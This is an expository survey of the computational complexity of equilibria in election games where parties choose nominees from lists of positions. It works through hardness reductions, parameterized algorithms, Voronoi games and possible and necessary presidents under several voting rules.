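Suppose the two parties nominate 15 and 25. The centre-left party gets the five voters at 11, and the centre-right party gets the six at 21. If the centre-left party switches to 20, it wins the six voters at 21 but loses the five at 11 to the party at 5, so it gains one vote. This leaves the centre-right party with no votes, so it switches to 35 to win the three voters there. The centre-left party can now hold the voters at 21 without being at 20, so it goes back to 15 and gets 11 votes. The centre-right party then returns to 25, where it gets six votes instead of three.

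The proof for evenly spread voters fails here because a party can change its vote share by moving within a gap. With neighbours at 5 and 25, the centre-left party wins the voters from 10 to 20, including the group at 11, if its nominee is at 15. If its nominee is at 20, it wins the voters from 12.5 to 22.5, which include the group at 21 instead.

Deligkas, Eiben and Goldsmith (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Hotelling-Downs with Party Nominees*, found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether non-overlapping parties have an equilibrium, even if some nominees cost more than others. The problem is NP-complete when any number of parties can overlap freely.

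## Why is it hard to tell whether several parties can reach an equilibrium?

When all parties choose from the same list of positions, Bhaskar and Pyne compare the lowest vote share with the most that an extra agent could get, because the agent with the lowest share can move anywhere the extra agent could. When each party has its own list, the party with the fewest votes may be unable to enter the gap that offers the most votes, and the only party that can enter it may already do better where it is.

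Suppose there is one voter at each point from 0 to 8, and three parties have nominees at 3, 4 and 5. They get four votes, one vote and four votes. An extra agent at 2 would get three. If all the parties chose from a common list of positions that included 2, the party at 4 would move there, so this would not be an equilibrium. Now suppose that only the party at 5 has a candidate at 2, and that the other two parties have no alternatives. The party at 4 can't move, and the party at 5 would drop from four votes to three if it moved to 2. The nominees are therefore in equilibrium, even though an extra agent at 2 would get more votes than the party at 4. If the candidate at 2 belongs to the party at 4 instead, that party would switch to get three votes instead of one, so the nominees are not in equilibrium.

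The test still works in one direction. If the nominees stand at different points and no extra agent could get more than the lowest share, no party gains by moving past a neighbour, whatever the lists are. But failing the test no longer rules out an equilibrium. To rule one out, we have to compare each party's votes with what it could get by nominating someone else on its list.

Separate lists can also make the algorithm that places parties from left to right impractical. When parties share a list, they are interchangeable, so the algorithm only has to count how many it has placed. But when each has its own list, the algorithm has to record which parties it has placed, and 20 parties can form about a million subsets (40 can form about a trillion). It also has to store how many votes each party got, to check whether a position further along that party's list would be better. Deligkas and colleagues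 keep a separate record for every party whose range covers the current point, which is practical only if few ranges overlap.

Harrenstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a cleverer algorithm might avoid this bookkeeping in some cases, but probably not in all of them.

### Turning a logic problem into an election

The proof is a reduction from a problem already known to be NP-complete. It gives a fast way to turn any instance of that problem into an election that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the answer to the instance is yes. A fast test for equilibria would therefore also give a fast test for the original problem, and hence for every other NP-complete problem.

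The original problem is 3SAT. It has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is either a variable or its negation. For example, the clause "x or not y or z" fails only if x is false, y is true and z is false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. A clause with three different variables rules out only an eighth of the assignments, but a few hundred clauses can rule out all of them, or all but one. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ assignments to try.

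To build the election, cut the line into segments of nine points, with one segment for each variable and one for each clause, and number the points in every segment from 0 to 8. Let $q$ be the number of clauses. Each variable's segment has $6q$ voters at point 3, another $6q$ at point 5, and nobody elsewhere. Each clause's segment has just four voters, one each at 2, 3, 5 and 6. There are four kinds of party:

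| Party | Where its candidates are |
|---|---|
| Variable party (one per variable) | 3 and 5 in the variable's segment |
| Fixed party (one per variable) | 4 in the same segment |
| Clause party (one per clause) | one beside each of its three literals, plus 2 and 6 in the clause's own segment |
| Home rival (one per clause) | 3 and 5 in the clause's segment |

A variable party sets its variable to true by nominating its candidate at point 3, and to false by nominating its candidate at point 5. A clause party's candidate for a literal is at point 6 of the variable's segment if the literal is the variable itself, and at point 2 if it is the negation.

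A nominee wins votes only in its own segment. Every voter has a nominee at most three points away in the same segment, because the fixed parties and home rivals never leave their segments. Any nominee in another segment is at least five points away.

### One clause worked out

For example, a problem with three variables and one clause, "x or not y or z", gives a line with four segments and 36 points. There are eight parties and 40 voters, with six voters at each occupied point in the variable segments.

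Suppose the clause party nominates its candidate in the x segment, at point 6. The votes there depend on what the x party does:

| x party's nominee | x party | Fixed party at 4 | Clause party at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (x is true) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 (x is false) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the x party is at 3, it gets the six voters there. The six voters at 5 are one step from both the fixed party and the clause party, so those two parties get three votes each. If the x party is at 5, it gets the six voters there, the fixed party gets the six at 3, and the clause party gets no votes in the segment. The y segment works the other way round, because the clause contains "not y". The clause party's candidate there is at 2 and gets three votes if the y party is at 5, and none if it is at 3.

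The x party gets six votes in either row, and would also get six if the clause party were elsewhere. It therefore never gains by switching, and any combination of true and false is stable as far as the variable parties are concerned.

The clause party can also return to its own segment, where it competes with its home rival for four voters. The table lists the clause party's votes first.

| | Home rival at 3 | Home rival at 5 |
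|---|---|---|
| Clause party at 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Clause party at 6 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

The clause party gets more votes on the opposite side of the segment from its home rival, while the rival gets more votes next to the clause party. Suppose the clause party starts at 2 and the rival at 3. The clause party moves to 6 and gets two votes instead of one. The rival then moves to 5 and gets three instead of two. The clause party returns to 2, the rival returns to 3, and the cycle repeats. The earlier two-party example, with candidates at 1 and 7 against 2 and 6, has the same kind of cycle. If the clause party is away, the home rival gets all four votes from either position and has no reason to move.

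The clause party gets three votes if it nominates a candidate next to a true literal, none next to a false one, and one or two at home. If at least one of its literals is true, it nominates the candidate next to a true one and has no reason to switch. If all three are false, it nominates its home candidate, and the parties keep switching candidates without reaching an equilibrium.

This election has equilibria, since seven of the eight assignments satisfy the clause, but the parties might never reach one. If they start from the eighth assignment, with x false, y true and z false, the clause party and its home rival chase each other indefinitely. Any one of the three variable parties could stop them by switching, but none has a reason to, since each gets six votes either way. So even when an outsider can easily spot an equilibrium, the parties may never find it by taking turns to improve their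 own positions.

### If some assignment satisfies every clause

With more clauses, several clause parties may nominate candidates at the same point. Beside a true literal, they share $3q$ votes, half of the $6q$ voters at the contested point. Even if all $q$ clause parties nominate in the same segment, each gets three votes, more than the two it could get at home. The number of voters in the variable segments therefore has to grow with the number of clauses.

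Suppose the variable parties choose an assignment that satisfies every clause, and each clause party stands beside one of its true literals. The variable parties, fixed parties and home rivals have nothing to gain by moving, and no clause party wants to go home or stand beside a false literal. But a clause party with two or three true literals might prefer a less crowded segment. If there are $\lambda_i$ clause parties in segment $i$ and $\lambda_j$ in segment $j$, a party gains by moving from $i$ to $j$ when

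$$\frac{3q}{\lambda_j+1} > \frac{3q}{\lambda_i}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda_j + 1 < \lambda_i.$$

Each such move makes the numbers more equal, so the moves must eventually end. To prove this, Harrenstein and colleagues list the number of clause parties in each segment from smallest to largest, and order these lists like words in a dictionary. Suppose there are six clauses and three variables, and the segments hold 1, 1 and 4 clause parties. The four parties in the crowded segment share 18 votes, so each gets 4.5, but would get nine in either of the other segments. If one moves, the list becomes 1, 2, 3. Each party in the group of three now gets six votes, and one can get nine by joining the party that is alone. The list is then 2, 2, 2, and no clause party gains by moving.

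Every profitable move puts the row later in dictionary order, because one of the smaller numbers rises and any number that falls comes later in the row. There are finitely many rows, so one of those the clause parties can reach comes last, and no clause party can gain by moving from it. The arrangement that gives this row is an equilibrium, though it need not be perfectly even, since a clause party can only go where it has a true literal. One displayed inequality in the published proof compares segment $j$ with itself instead of with $i$, but the argument is sound once that is corrected.

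### If no assignment does

Suppose that no assignment satisfies every clause. Then whatever the variable parties choose, at least one clause has three false literals. If that clause's party has a nominee in a variable segment, the nominee gets no votes, and the party gains by switching to a nominee at home, who gets at least one. Once its nominee is at home, either the party or its home rival can always gain by switching nominees, so no combination of nominees is an equilibrium.

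If every clause must have three different variables, the smallest formula that can't be satisfied has eight clauses, one for each way of putting or omitting "not" before x, y and z. Each assignment of true or false to the variables breaks exactly one clause. The resulting election has 99 points, 320 voters and 22 parties, which can choose their nominees in 800 million ways, none of them stable. We know this because we can see that the clauses can't all be satisfied, but someone given only the list of voters and candidates would have to work it out.

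The recipe takes little time to carry out. With $v$ variables and $q$ clauses, it produces a line with $9(v+q)$ points and $2(v+q)$ parties. Each party needs at most five candidates, so the general problem stays hard even when the lists are short. The difficulty also doesn't depend on very large numbers, since the line is short and no point has more than $6q$ voters.

### An earlier proof on networks

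Dürr and Nguyen (2007) had proved a similar result fourteen years earlier, in *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs*, for a game in which all players have the same choices. In this Voronoi game, a graph replaces the line, meaning a set of points with links between some of them. There is a customer at every point, each player picks a point, and customers go to the player they can reach in the fewest steps. Deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

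The reduction starts from 3-Partition, which asks whether a set of numbers can be split into groups of three with equal sums. For example, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 can be split into 6, 6, 8 and 6, 7, 7, which each add up to 20. The numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 also add up to 40, but they can't be split this way because any group containing the 9 adds up to at least 21.

The graph has a point for each number, with a weight proportional to that number, and a weight works like a number of customers. Each possible group of three also has a point, linked to its three numbers. A separate part of the graph consists of nine equally weighted points on which two players never settle, because whoever moves can always get at least five of the nine. There is one more player than there are groups to form. If the numbers can be divided equally, each group has one player and the extra player has the nine points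 to itself. Dürr and Nguyen chose the weights so that five of the nine points are worth slightly less than a complete group and slightly more than any smaller share. A player who gets less than a full group therefore moves to the nine points, and the two players there keep moving. The nine points serve the same purpose as the clause party's home segment.

In 2007 Dürr and Nguyen believed that this was the first such result for a zero-sum game, one in which the players divide a fixed total. They dropped that remark from a later version of the article and added that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed.

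Hardness is less surprising on a graph than on a line, because a point in a graph can have any number of neighbours. The proof relies heavily on this. With six numbers, each number's point already has links to ten groups, so a player's choice can affect many others directly. On a line, a nominee has at most two neighbours, which is largely why Bhaskar and Pyne's algorithm is fast. The same contrast appears in competitive diffusion, a related game in which rivals choose starting points in a network and spread outwards from them. *Computational Complexity of Competitive Diffusion on (Un)weighted Graphs* (2014) shows that the equilibrium problem is hard on general graphs, but gives an algorithm for simple paths whose running time grows as the square of the number of points.

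In Harrenstein and colleagues' proof, a clause party has candidates in four segments of the line, which may be far apart. The party's choice of candidate connects these segments, much as links would in a graph. The line itself lacks such connections, but it hardly restricts what the proof can encode, because the candidate lists can join any part of it to any other.

Even with separate lists, a pure equilibrium is sometimes guaranteed. *Voronoi Choice Games* (Boppana, Hod and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which players choose from separate lists of points on a circle, with customers spread evenly around it. If no two players can choose the same point, there is always a pure equilibrium. Each player gets half the total length of the two gaps beside it, so it gains by jumping only if the gap it enters is longer than those two gaps together. The jump merges the two gaps it leaves and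 splits the longer one it enters. If we list the gaps from longest to shortest, every profitable jump moves the list earlier in dictionary order, so the jumps must eventually stop.

The argument needs both the even spread of customers and the circle. On a line, the agent at either end gets all the voters between it and that end, and can gain by moving inwards within the same gap. This is why the example with candidates at 1, 7, 2 and 6 could have no equilibrium. The rule for dividing customers matters too. If each player gets only the customers clockwise from its own point to the next player, Boppana and colleagues show that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists, even with four points per player.

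### Hard cases and ordinary elections

Checking a proposed equilibrium remains easy, and so does finding one when there are few parties. Six parties with five candidates each have only 15,625 combinations of nominees, which a computer can try almost instantly. For any fixed number of parties $n$ on a line with $k+1$ points, there are at most $(k+1)^n$ combinations, a fixed power of the number of points. But fifty parties with five candidates each have about $10^{35}$ combinations.

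The theorem therefore has little bearing on a race between two or three nominees. It would matter more for a large number of firms choosing among sites, or for a researcher who wants one program that handles every case. Someone can prove that an equilibrium exists by presenting one, but nobody knows a way to give an equally short proof, in every case, that there is none.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a method might still be fast on almost all the elections anyone would want to study. The best evidence on typical cases comes from Boppana and colleagues, who drew the players' points at random and let the players take turns switching. For the one-way game on the circle, they proved that if each player has two points, the average number of equilibria is between 0.38 and 2, however many players there are. With 10,000 players and two points each, their search found an equilibrium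 in 592 of 1,000 games. With 1,000 players and three points each, it found none in 1,000 games, although it could have missed some.

They also tried the ordinary nearest-point rule on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Some of these games have no equilibrium, and they suspect that deciding which ones do is NP-hard. Yet the search found an equilibrium in at least 998 of every 1,000 random games in which players wanted as much territory as possible. With 1,000 players, every successful search finished within 19 rounds. The problem may therefore be hard in the worst case even though almost all random games of this kind have an equilibrium. These results come from random points rather than elections, so we can't infer from them how often parties on a line would settle.

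The elections in the hardness proof are unlike real ones. A clause party may have candidates at opposite ends of the line and none between them. Deligkas and colleagues point out that a real party's candidates are usually not spread very widely, and that parties tend to overlap with few others. The proof also needs a separate home rival for every clause, whose only purpose is to keep a clause party from settling.

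The hardness result also depends on parties caring about a single vote. In any of these elections, we can pick an arbitrary assignment and let the clause parties with a true literal spread out until none gains by moving. We put every other clause party at point 6 of its own segment, with its home rival at 3. Only the home rivals of the unsatisfied clauses can then gain by switching, and each gains exactly one vote. In the example with eight clauses, only one party could do better, by one vote out of 320. So although an exact equilibrium is hard to detect in these elections, it takes almost no work to find a combination of nominees in which no party can gain more than one vote by switching.

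*Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* shows that the problem is still NP-hard when parties instead care only about winning, even if all voters have single-peaked preferences.

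## Which limits on the parties make an equilibrium easier to find?

The hardness proof by Harrenstein and colleagues relies on parties whose candidates are scattered along the whole line. Deligkas and colleagues asked which features of the parties make the problem hard, and how much easier it becomes when those features are limited. They also allowed some nominees to cost more than others.

### Nominees who cost something

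One candidate may need more advertising than another, or may stand for a policy the party has not yet invested in. The model subtracts this cost from the party's votes. If the position $s$ attracts $u(s)$ votes, $n_s$ parties share it, and the nominee costs $p(s)$, the party's payoff is

$$\frac{u(s)}{n_s} - p(s).$$

The cost is measured in votes, so anyone applying the model has to decide how many votes a sum of money is worth. Two parties may face different costs at the same position. A party's cost is called uniform if it is the same for all of its candidates, and a uniform cost has no effect on the party's choice.

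Suppose there is one voter at each point from 1 to 20, and four parties have these candidates:

| Party | Candidates |
|---|---|
| A | 2 and 5 |
| B | 4 and 8 |
| C | 5 and 7 |
| D | 14 and 17 |

Without costs, B nominates its candidate at 8 in every equilibrium. In one of them, the nominees of A, B, C and D are at 5, 8, 5 and 14, with 3, 4.5, 3 and 9.5 votes. If the candidate at 8 costs B four votes, B's payoff there falls to 0.5, so B switches to 4 and gets four votes. C then moves to 7, and A moves to 2. The new equilibrium is 2, 4, 7 and 14, so a cost to one party has changed the nominees of three.

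### Four measures

A party's range runs from its leftmost candidate to its rightmost, including any points between them where it has nobody. Deligkas and colleagues measure the parties in four main ways:

- The overlap is the largest number of ranges that cover a single point. It is 3 in the example, because the ranges of A, B and C all cover point 5.
- The discrepancy is the greatest distance between two candidates of the same party. Here it is 4, from party B.
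- The span is the distance between the leftmost and rightmost candidates of all the parties together, which is 15.
- The number of distinct positions is 7, because A and C both have a candidate at 5.

A fifth party with candidates at 2 and 17 would raise the overlap to 4 and the discrepancy to 15 without changing the other two measures.

The question is how the running time grows when one of these measures, $k$, is small and the rest of the election is large. An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if its running time is some function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed power of the input size $n$. In an XP algorithm, the power itself may grow with $k$. Both are polynomial for any fixed $k$, but they can differ enormously. With an input of size 1,000, typical running times might be:

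| $k$ | FPT: $2^k \times n$ steps | XP: $n^k$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 32,000 | $10^{15}$ |
| 10 | about 1 million | $10^{30}$ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes twelve days to perform $10^{15}$ steps and far longer than the age of the universe to perform $10^{30}$. If a problem is W[1]-hard for some measure, an FPT algorithm for it would also give FPT algorithms for a large family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible that such algorithms exist.

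The results are as follows.

| What is small | Result | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | XP, and W[1]-hard | any |
| Overlap and discrepancy | FPT | any |
| Distinct positions | FPT | uniform |
| Span | FPT | uniform |
| Discrepancy | XP | any |

The result for span follows from the one for positions, since a span of 15 contains at most 16 positions. The paper also lists an FPT result for a small number of parties with a small discrepancy. Here it is enough to try every combination of nominees, since $n$ parties with discrepancy $d$ have at most $(d+1)^n$ combinations.

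### Moving along the line when few parties overlap

The algorithm for small overlap moves along the line one point at a time. For each party whose range covers the current point, it records the position of the party's nominee, how many parties share that position, and the nearest occupied positions to the left and right of it. It also records the nearest occupied positions on either side of the current point. Some of these positions lie further along the line, so the algorithm tries every possibility and later discards the wrong ones.

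This is enough to check whether an open party would gain by nominating someone at the current point. The votes the party gets now depend on its nominee's position, the nearest occupied position on each side, and the number of parties sharing the nominee's position. Its votes at the current point would depend on the occupied positions on either side of that point. If the party's own nominee stands alone at one of those positions, the switch would empty it, so the algorithm uses the recorded neighbour beyond it. The algorithm need not check other parties at this point, because it has already tested every candidate of those whose ranges have ended, and those whose ranges have not begun have no candidates to test yet.

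In the example, no party is open at point 10. A, B and C can choose their nominees in eight ways, but the nearest nominee to the left of 10 must be at 5, 7 or 8, and the nearest to the right must be at 14 or 17, so at most six records replace 16 combinations. As in Bhaskar and Pyne's algorithm, each record needs only one stored set of choices.

The number of records depends on the discrepancy $d$ as well as the overlap. An open party has at most $d+1$ candidates. The nearest nominee to the left of the party's own may be within $d$ points. If not, it must belong to the range that ends last before the party's own nominee, because someone in that range has to stand. Including the case where there is no left neighbour, there are at most $2d+2$ possibilities on the left, and the same bound holds on the right. With a discrepancy of 4, there can be up to 100 million records per point by this count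 when the overlap is 2, and about 340 billion when it is 3. Many of these records contradict themselves, so a good program would handle fewer, but each extra overlapping party still adds a lot of computation.

If the overlap and the discrepancy are both small, the number of records per point does not grow with the length of the line, so the problem is FPT. If only the overlap is small, $d$ can be almost as large as the line, and the algorithm is only XP. An overlap of 1 means that the parties have separate ranges.

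### Why small overlap is not enough for an FPT algorithm

Deligkas and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by overlap, even when no candidate has a cost. Their proof starts from a problem about a network whose points are divided into groups, with certain pairs of groups marked. The task is to choose one point from each group so that the two points chosen from each marked pair of groups are linked.

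The proof gives every point in the network a number and builds an election in which the parties' nominees represent a choice of points and links. Each group has its own segment of the line, where one party's nominee represents the chosen point. Each marked pair of groups has a row of segments, one for each link between them, and exactly one segment should end up free to represent the chosen link.

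Two further parties ensure that the link ends at the chosen point. Let $x$ be the number of the chosen point, $x'$ the number of the link's end in that group, and $M$ a large constant. The first party gets $M+2x+1$ votes in the group's segment and could get $M+2x'$ in the link's segment, so it moves if $x'$ is larger than $x$. The second gets $M+2x'+1$ votes in the link's segment and could get $M+2x+½$ in the group's segment, so it moves if $x'$ is smaller than $x$, and therefore both stay only if $x'=x$.

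A row of filler parties occupies the links that are not chosen. There is one fewer filler than links, and each filler can stand in either of two neighbouring segments. A filler alone in a segment gets $2(M+x+y)$ votes, where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of the link's two ends. If two fillers shared a segment, at least two other segments would be empty, and the parties would not represent exactly one link. The proof prevents this by ordering the segments by increasing $x+y$, so that one of the two sharing fillers can always gain by moving to the next segment, even if it must share that one too.

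If two neighbouring segments had the same sum, this filler might have no reason to move. Every pair of numbers must therefore have a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 fail because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, but 1, 2, 5 and 7 work. Mathematicians call such a list a Sidon sequence. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) also work, but the hundredth has 30 digits, and the line has to be longer than the largest number. A 1941 result by Paul Erdős and Pál Turán gives a hundred suitable numbers no larger than 80,000.

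The network can be huge while the overlap stays small, because only a few parties for each group have candidates in distant segments. With four groups and every pair marked, the overlap is at most 23 however many points the network has. An FPT algorithm for small overlap would therefore give one for the network problem with few groups. The proof also shows that the exponent in the running time must grow almost in proportion to the overlap if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that 3SAT cannot be solved in much less than exponential time. A version of Bhaskar and Pyne's paper dated 30 November 2026 still describes the 2022 algorithm as the best possible under this hypothesis.

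The problem is hard only when the parties' ranges overlap and their lists differ. When all parties have the same list, their ranges overlap completely, but Bhaskar and Pyne's algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

### Many parties at a few positions

If there are only a few distinct positions, there are only a few possible lists. Parties with the same list and uniform costs are interchangeable, so we only need to find how many of them nominate someone at each position.

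Suppose there are 20 voters at point 1, 50 at point 2 and 30 at point 3. Six parties have candidates at 1 and 2, and four have candidates at 2 and 3. The algorithm first tries each possible answer to two questions: whether each position has no nominee, one, or at least two, and which lists those nominees come from. Take the case with at least two nominees at every position, and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the numbers of parties there. As with a common list, no party then frees any voters by leaving, so a party at 1 has no reason to move to 2 when

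$$\frac{20}{x_1} \geq \frac{50}{x_2+1}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 20(x_2+1) \geq 50x_1.$$

The second form is linear, meaning that it never multiplies two unknowns together. Each of the four possible moves gives one such inequality. Two parties at point 1, five at point 2 and three at point 3 satisfy all four, and each party gets ten votes.

Finding whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities is called integer programming. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that it is FPT in the number of unknowns, which here depends on the number of positions, not the number of parties. The inequalities would be the same with 60 and 40 parties instead of six and four.

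The method needs uniform costs because a difference in cost between points 1 and 2 would make the inequality nonlinear by adding a multiple of $x_1(x_2+1)$. It is also much less practical than "FPT" suggests, because the paper's bound on the number of unknowns is 27 for three positions, 903 for seven and over 10,000 for ten, and the number of cases to try first grows even faster. The method is more practical if the parties use only a few of the possible lists.

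When the discrepancy is small but there are many positions, the algorithm can count parties in a similar way as it moves along the line. It records how many parties with each list stand at each nearby position, so a thousand parties with candidates at 5 and 6 add only a few numbers to the record. The paper's bound on the number of records is again polynomial for any fixed discrepancy, but its degree is at least 27 for a discrepancy of 1 and at least 165 for a discrepancy of 2. The published sketch groups parties by list alone. This works when costs are uniform, but parties with the same list and different costs are not interchangeable, and the sketch does not explain how to handle them.

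### Which party systems fit these limits

Deligkas and colleagues expect small overlap and small discrepancy to be common, but do not measure any real parties. Small overlap seems plausible for a country where each party competes mainly with one or two neighbours. A single broad party with candidates everywhere would add only one to the overlap, though it would make the discrepancy large. Small discrepancy would fit a country with many small, disciplined parties crowded into the same part of the spectrum. A small number of positions makes sense if voters see only rough categories such as left, centre and right.

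Most national elections have few enough parties for a computer to try every combination, so these algorithms matter more for markets with dozens of firms.

Limiting how voters see the parties can also make an equilibrium easier to find. Faliszewski and colleagues assume that all voters agree on the order of the parties from left to right, but may disagree about the order of candidates within a party. One voter may think a local politician is the most moderate in the party, while another thinks the same person is the most extreme. Under this assumption, deciding whether an equilibrium exists takes polynomial time if parties care only about winning. Checking whether a given set of voters fits the assumption also takes polynomial time.

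### The questions left open in 2022

Deligkas and colleagues asked whether the result for few positions holds when costs are not uniform, and whether the problem is FPT for small discrepancy. Both questions appear to be open. They also suggested letting each party choose several positions at once. *The Facility Advantage in the One-Round Discrete Voronoi Game on a Line* (2026) studies a related game in which two players place several facilities each. That game has polynomial-time algorithms, but its players move one after the other and can use any point on the line, so the algorithms do not settle the question for parties with lists of allowed positions.

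The last question, which does have an answer, concerns two parties that may choose nominees at random, so an equilibrium always exists. With uniform costs, the two payoffs always have the same sum, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Deligkas and colleagues did not know whether an equilibrium could also be found in polynomial time with general costs or whether the problem became PPAD-complete, which would mean that probably no efficient algorithm can find one in every case.

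It is still possible. Imagine that each party pays the cost of its nominee to its rival. If party 1 gets $a$ of the $V$ votes and the nominees cost $c_1$ and $c_2$, the payoffs become

$$a - c_1 + c_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V - a - c_2 + c_1,$$

which always add up to $V$. The payment a party receives depends only on its rival's choice, so it does not change which of the party's own candidates is best. The equilibria are therefore the same as before, and linear programming finds one.

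*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) already studied games that can be converted in this way, and *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) writes out a proof that such payments leave the equilibria unchanged. *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (Lahiri, 2025) gives a linear program for games with this kind of payoff. It does not mention parties or elections, but its result covers them.

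Take the earlier example with nine voters, where party 1 has candidates at 1 and 7 and party 2 has them at 2 and 6, and let the candidate at 7 cost party 1 one vote. With the imaginary payment included, the payoffs are:

| | Party 2 nominates 2 | Party 2 nominates 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 nominates 1 | 2, 7 | 4, 5 |
| Party 1 nominates 7 | 3, 6 | 1, 8 |

The numbers in every cell add up to nine. Without the cost, each party would nominate each of its two candidates with probability ½. With the cost, party 1 still nominates the expensive candidate half the time, because any other probability would make one of party 2's candidates a better choice for party 2 than the other. Party 2 now nominates its candidate at position 2 three quarters of the time.

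## What changes when parties want to win under a given voting rule?

Most of the parties discussed so far want as many votes as possible. A party that only wants its nominee to win gains nothing from a narrow defeat, and it may have to accept fewer votes to win.

Suppose 15 voters are on a line, with four at point 3, three at 6, three at 9 and five at 12. One party's nominee is at 0 and another's is at 12. A third party can nominate someone at 4 or at 8.

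| Middle party's nominee | Votes for the party at 0 | Votes for the middle party | Votes for the party at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The party gets more votes with the candidate at 4 but wins only with the candidate at 8. Choosing the candidate at 8 gives up four voters to a party too weak to win even with them, and takes three from the party that would otherwise have won. With only two parties, a party can't turn a loss into a win by choosing a candidate who gets fewer votes.

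### Winning for some nominations, or for all

Parties sometimes change nominees because of the polls. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) mentions the Democrats' replacement of Joe Biden with Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election. In Poland in 2020, Civic Platform replaced Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska, who had won its primary, with Rafał Trzaskowski, who also lost.

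In *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?* (2016), Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues studied two questions about a party in this position. The first is whether it has a possible president, a candidate who wins for at least one choice of nominees by the other parties. The second is whether it has a necessary president, a candidate who wins whatever nominees the other parties choose. Both questions assume that the party knows how every voter ranks every candidate, and neither assumes that the other parties choose sensibly.

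Under plurality, where the nominee with the most votes wins, deciding whether a candidate is a possible president is NP-complete. Deciding whether a candidate is a necessary president is coNP-complete. This is equally hard, but a "no" answer can be checked quickly, given one set of nominees that defeats the candidate.

A short proof by Cechlárová and Schlotter works even if no party has more than two candidates. It starts from a version of 3SAT in which every literal appears in exactly two clauses. Each variable becomes a party with one candidate for "true" and one for "false". Two other parties have one candidate each, $p$ and $w$. If there are $m$ clauses, $2m+2$ voters rank $w$ first and $2m+1$ rank $p$ first. Each clause also has two voters, who rank its three literals first and $p$ next.

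If the nominees satisfy every clause, all the clause voters have a nominee they prefer to $p$, and $w$ wins by one vote. If they leave a clause unsatisfied, its two voters vote for $p$, who then wins. No literal can win, since it gets at most four votes. So $p$ is a necessary president exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

If the voters and candidates are on a line, finding a necessary president takes polynomial time, because a nominee's votes depend only on the nearest nominee on each side. To find out whether $p$ can lose to $w$, an algorithm can try every choice of neighbours for the two, which determines both vote totals, and check that each remaining party has a candidate outside the gaps between them and their neighbours. Finding a possible president is still NP-complete on a line, because the party has to keep every rival's total down at once. Faliszewski and colleagues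 showed that this also takes polynomial time if no party has a candidate between two candidates of another.

### Rules that elect whoever beats everyone else

A Condorcet winner is a nominee who would beat every other nominee in a head-to-head vote. Plurality can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but Condorcet-consistent rules always elect one if one exists. Two such rules are Copeland's rule and maximin. Copeland's rule gives each nominee a point for every rival it beats head to head, while maximin scores each nominee by the number of votes it gets in its worst head-to-head contest. Under both rules, the nominee with the highest score wins.

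Under these rules, on a line with an odd number of voters, the nominee nearest the median beats all the others. The party with the candidate nearest the median can therefore win by nominating that candidate, whatever the other parties do. Apart from ties, no other party can gain by switching, so there is always an equilibrium. In the example with 15 voters, the median is 9, and the middle party wins with its candidate at 8.

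If voters can rank the candidates in any order, there may be no Condorcet winner. Grzegorz Lisowski observed that it is still easy to tell whether a candidate $p$ could become one, because every other party only needs to have a potential nominee whom $p$ beats. But Copeland's rule can also elect a nominee who loses to some rivals, provided that the others lose to more. The parties' choices then affect one another, since a nominee who loses to $p$ may beat or lose to $p$'s competitors.

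Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025), in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, found that this makes the search for a possible president hard even in tiny electorates. Under Copeland's rule, the problem is NP-complete with three voters and at most two candidates per party. Under Maximin, it takes polynomial time with up to three voters and is NP-complete from four. The two rules also differ when there are few parties. For Maximin the problem is FPT in the number of parties, while for Copeland it is W[1]-hard even with a fixed number of voters, provided there are at least four. (These results require an outright win. The 2016 paper counts a tie for first place as a win, as does *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026), which studies another rule.)

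Necessary presidents are easier to find. Cechlárová and Schlotter give polynomial-time algorithms for Copeland, Maximin and Borda. Under Borda, each voter gives a nominee one point for every nominee they rank lower. A third nominee therefore adds a point to $w$'s lead over $p$ for each voter who ranks it below $w$ and above $p$, and takes one away for each voter who ranks it below $p$ and above $w$. These effects add up, so the algorithm can find each party's most damaging candidate separately. Under plurality they don't add up. In the proof above, once one true literal has taken a clause's two voters away from $p$, a second true literal in the same clause makes no difference.

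### Candidates who can shift a little

In Sabato and colleagues' model, each candidate has their own interval of positions. Candidates want to win, but they may also care who wins if they don't. A fixed order or a random draw breaks ties when candidates are equally near a voter or have equal scores.

If candidates could stand anywhere rather than only within their intervals, and a fixed order settled ties, the candidate at the top of that order would win in every equilibrium. That candidate could copy the position of whoever would win in their absence and take all of that rival's votes. The intervals must include their endpoints, because otherwise two candidates to the left of all the voters could each keep edging further right without ever reaching a best position.

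With such intervals, an odd number of voters and a fixed order for breaking ties, every Condorcet-consistent rule has an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the winner is the candidate who can get closest to the median, with the fixed order deciding between candidates who can get equally close. If ties are broken at random, an equilibrium may not exist, even with an odd number of voters.

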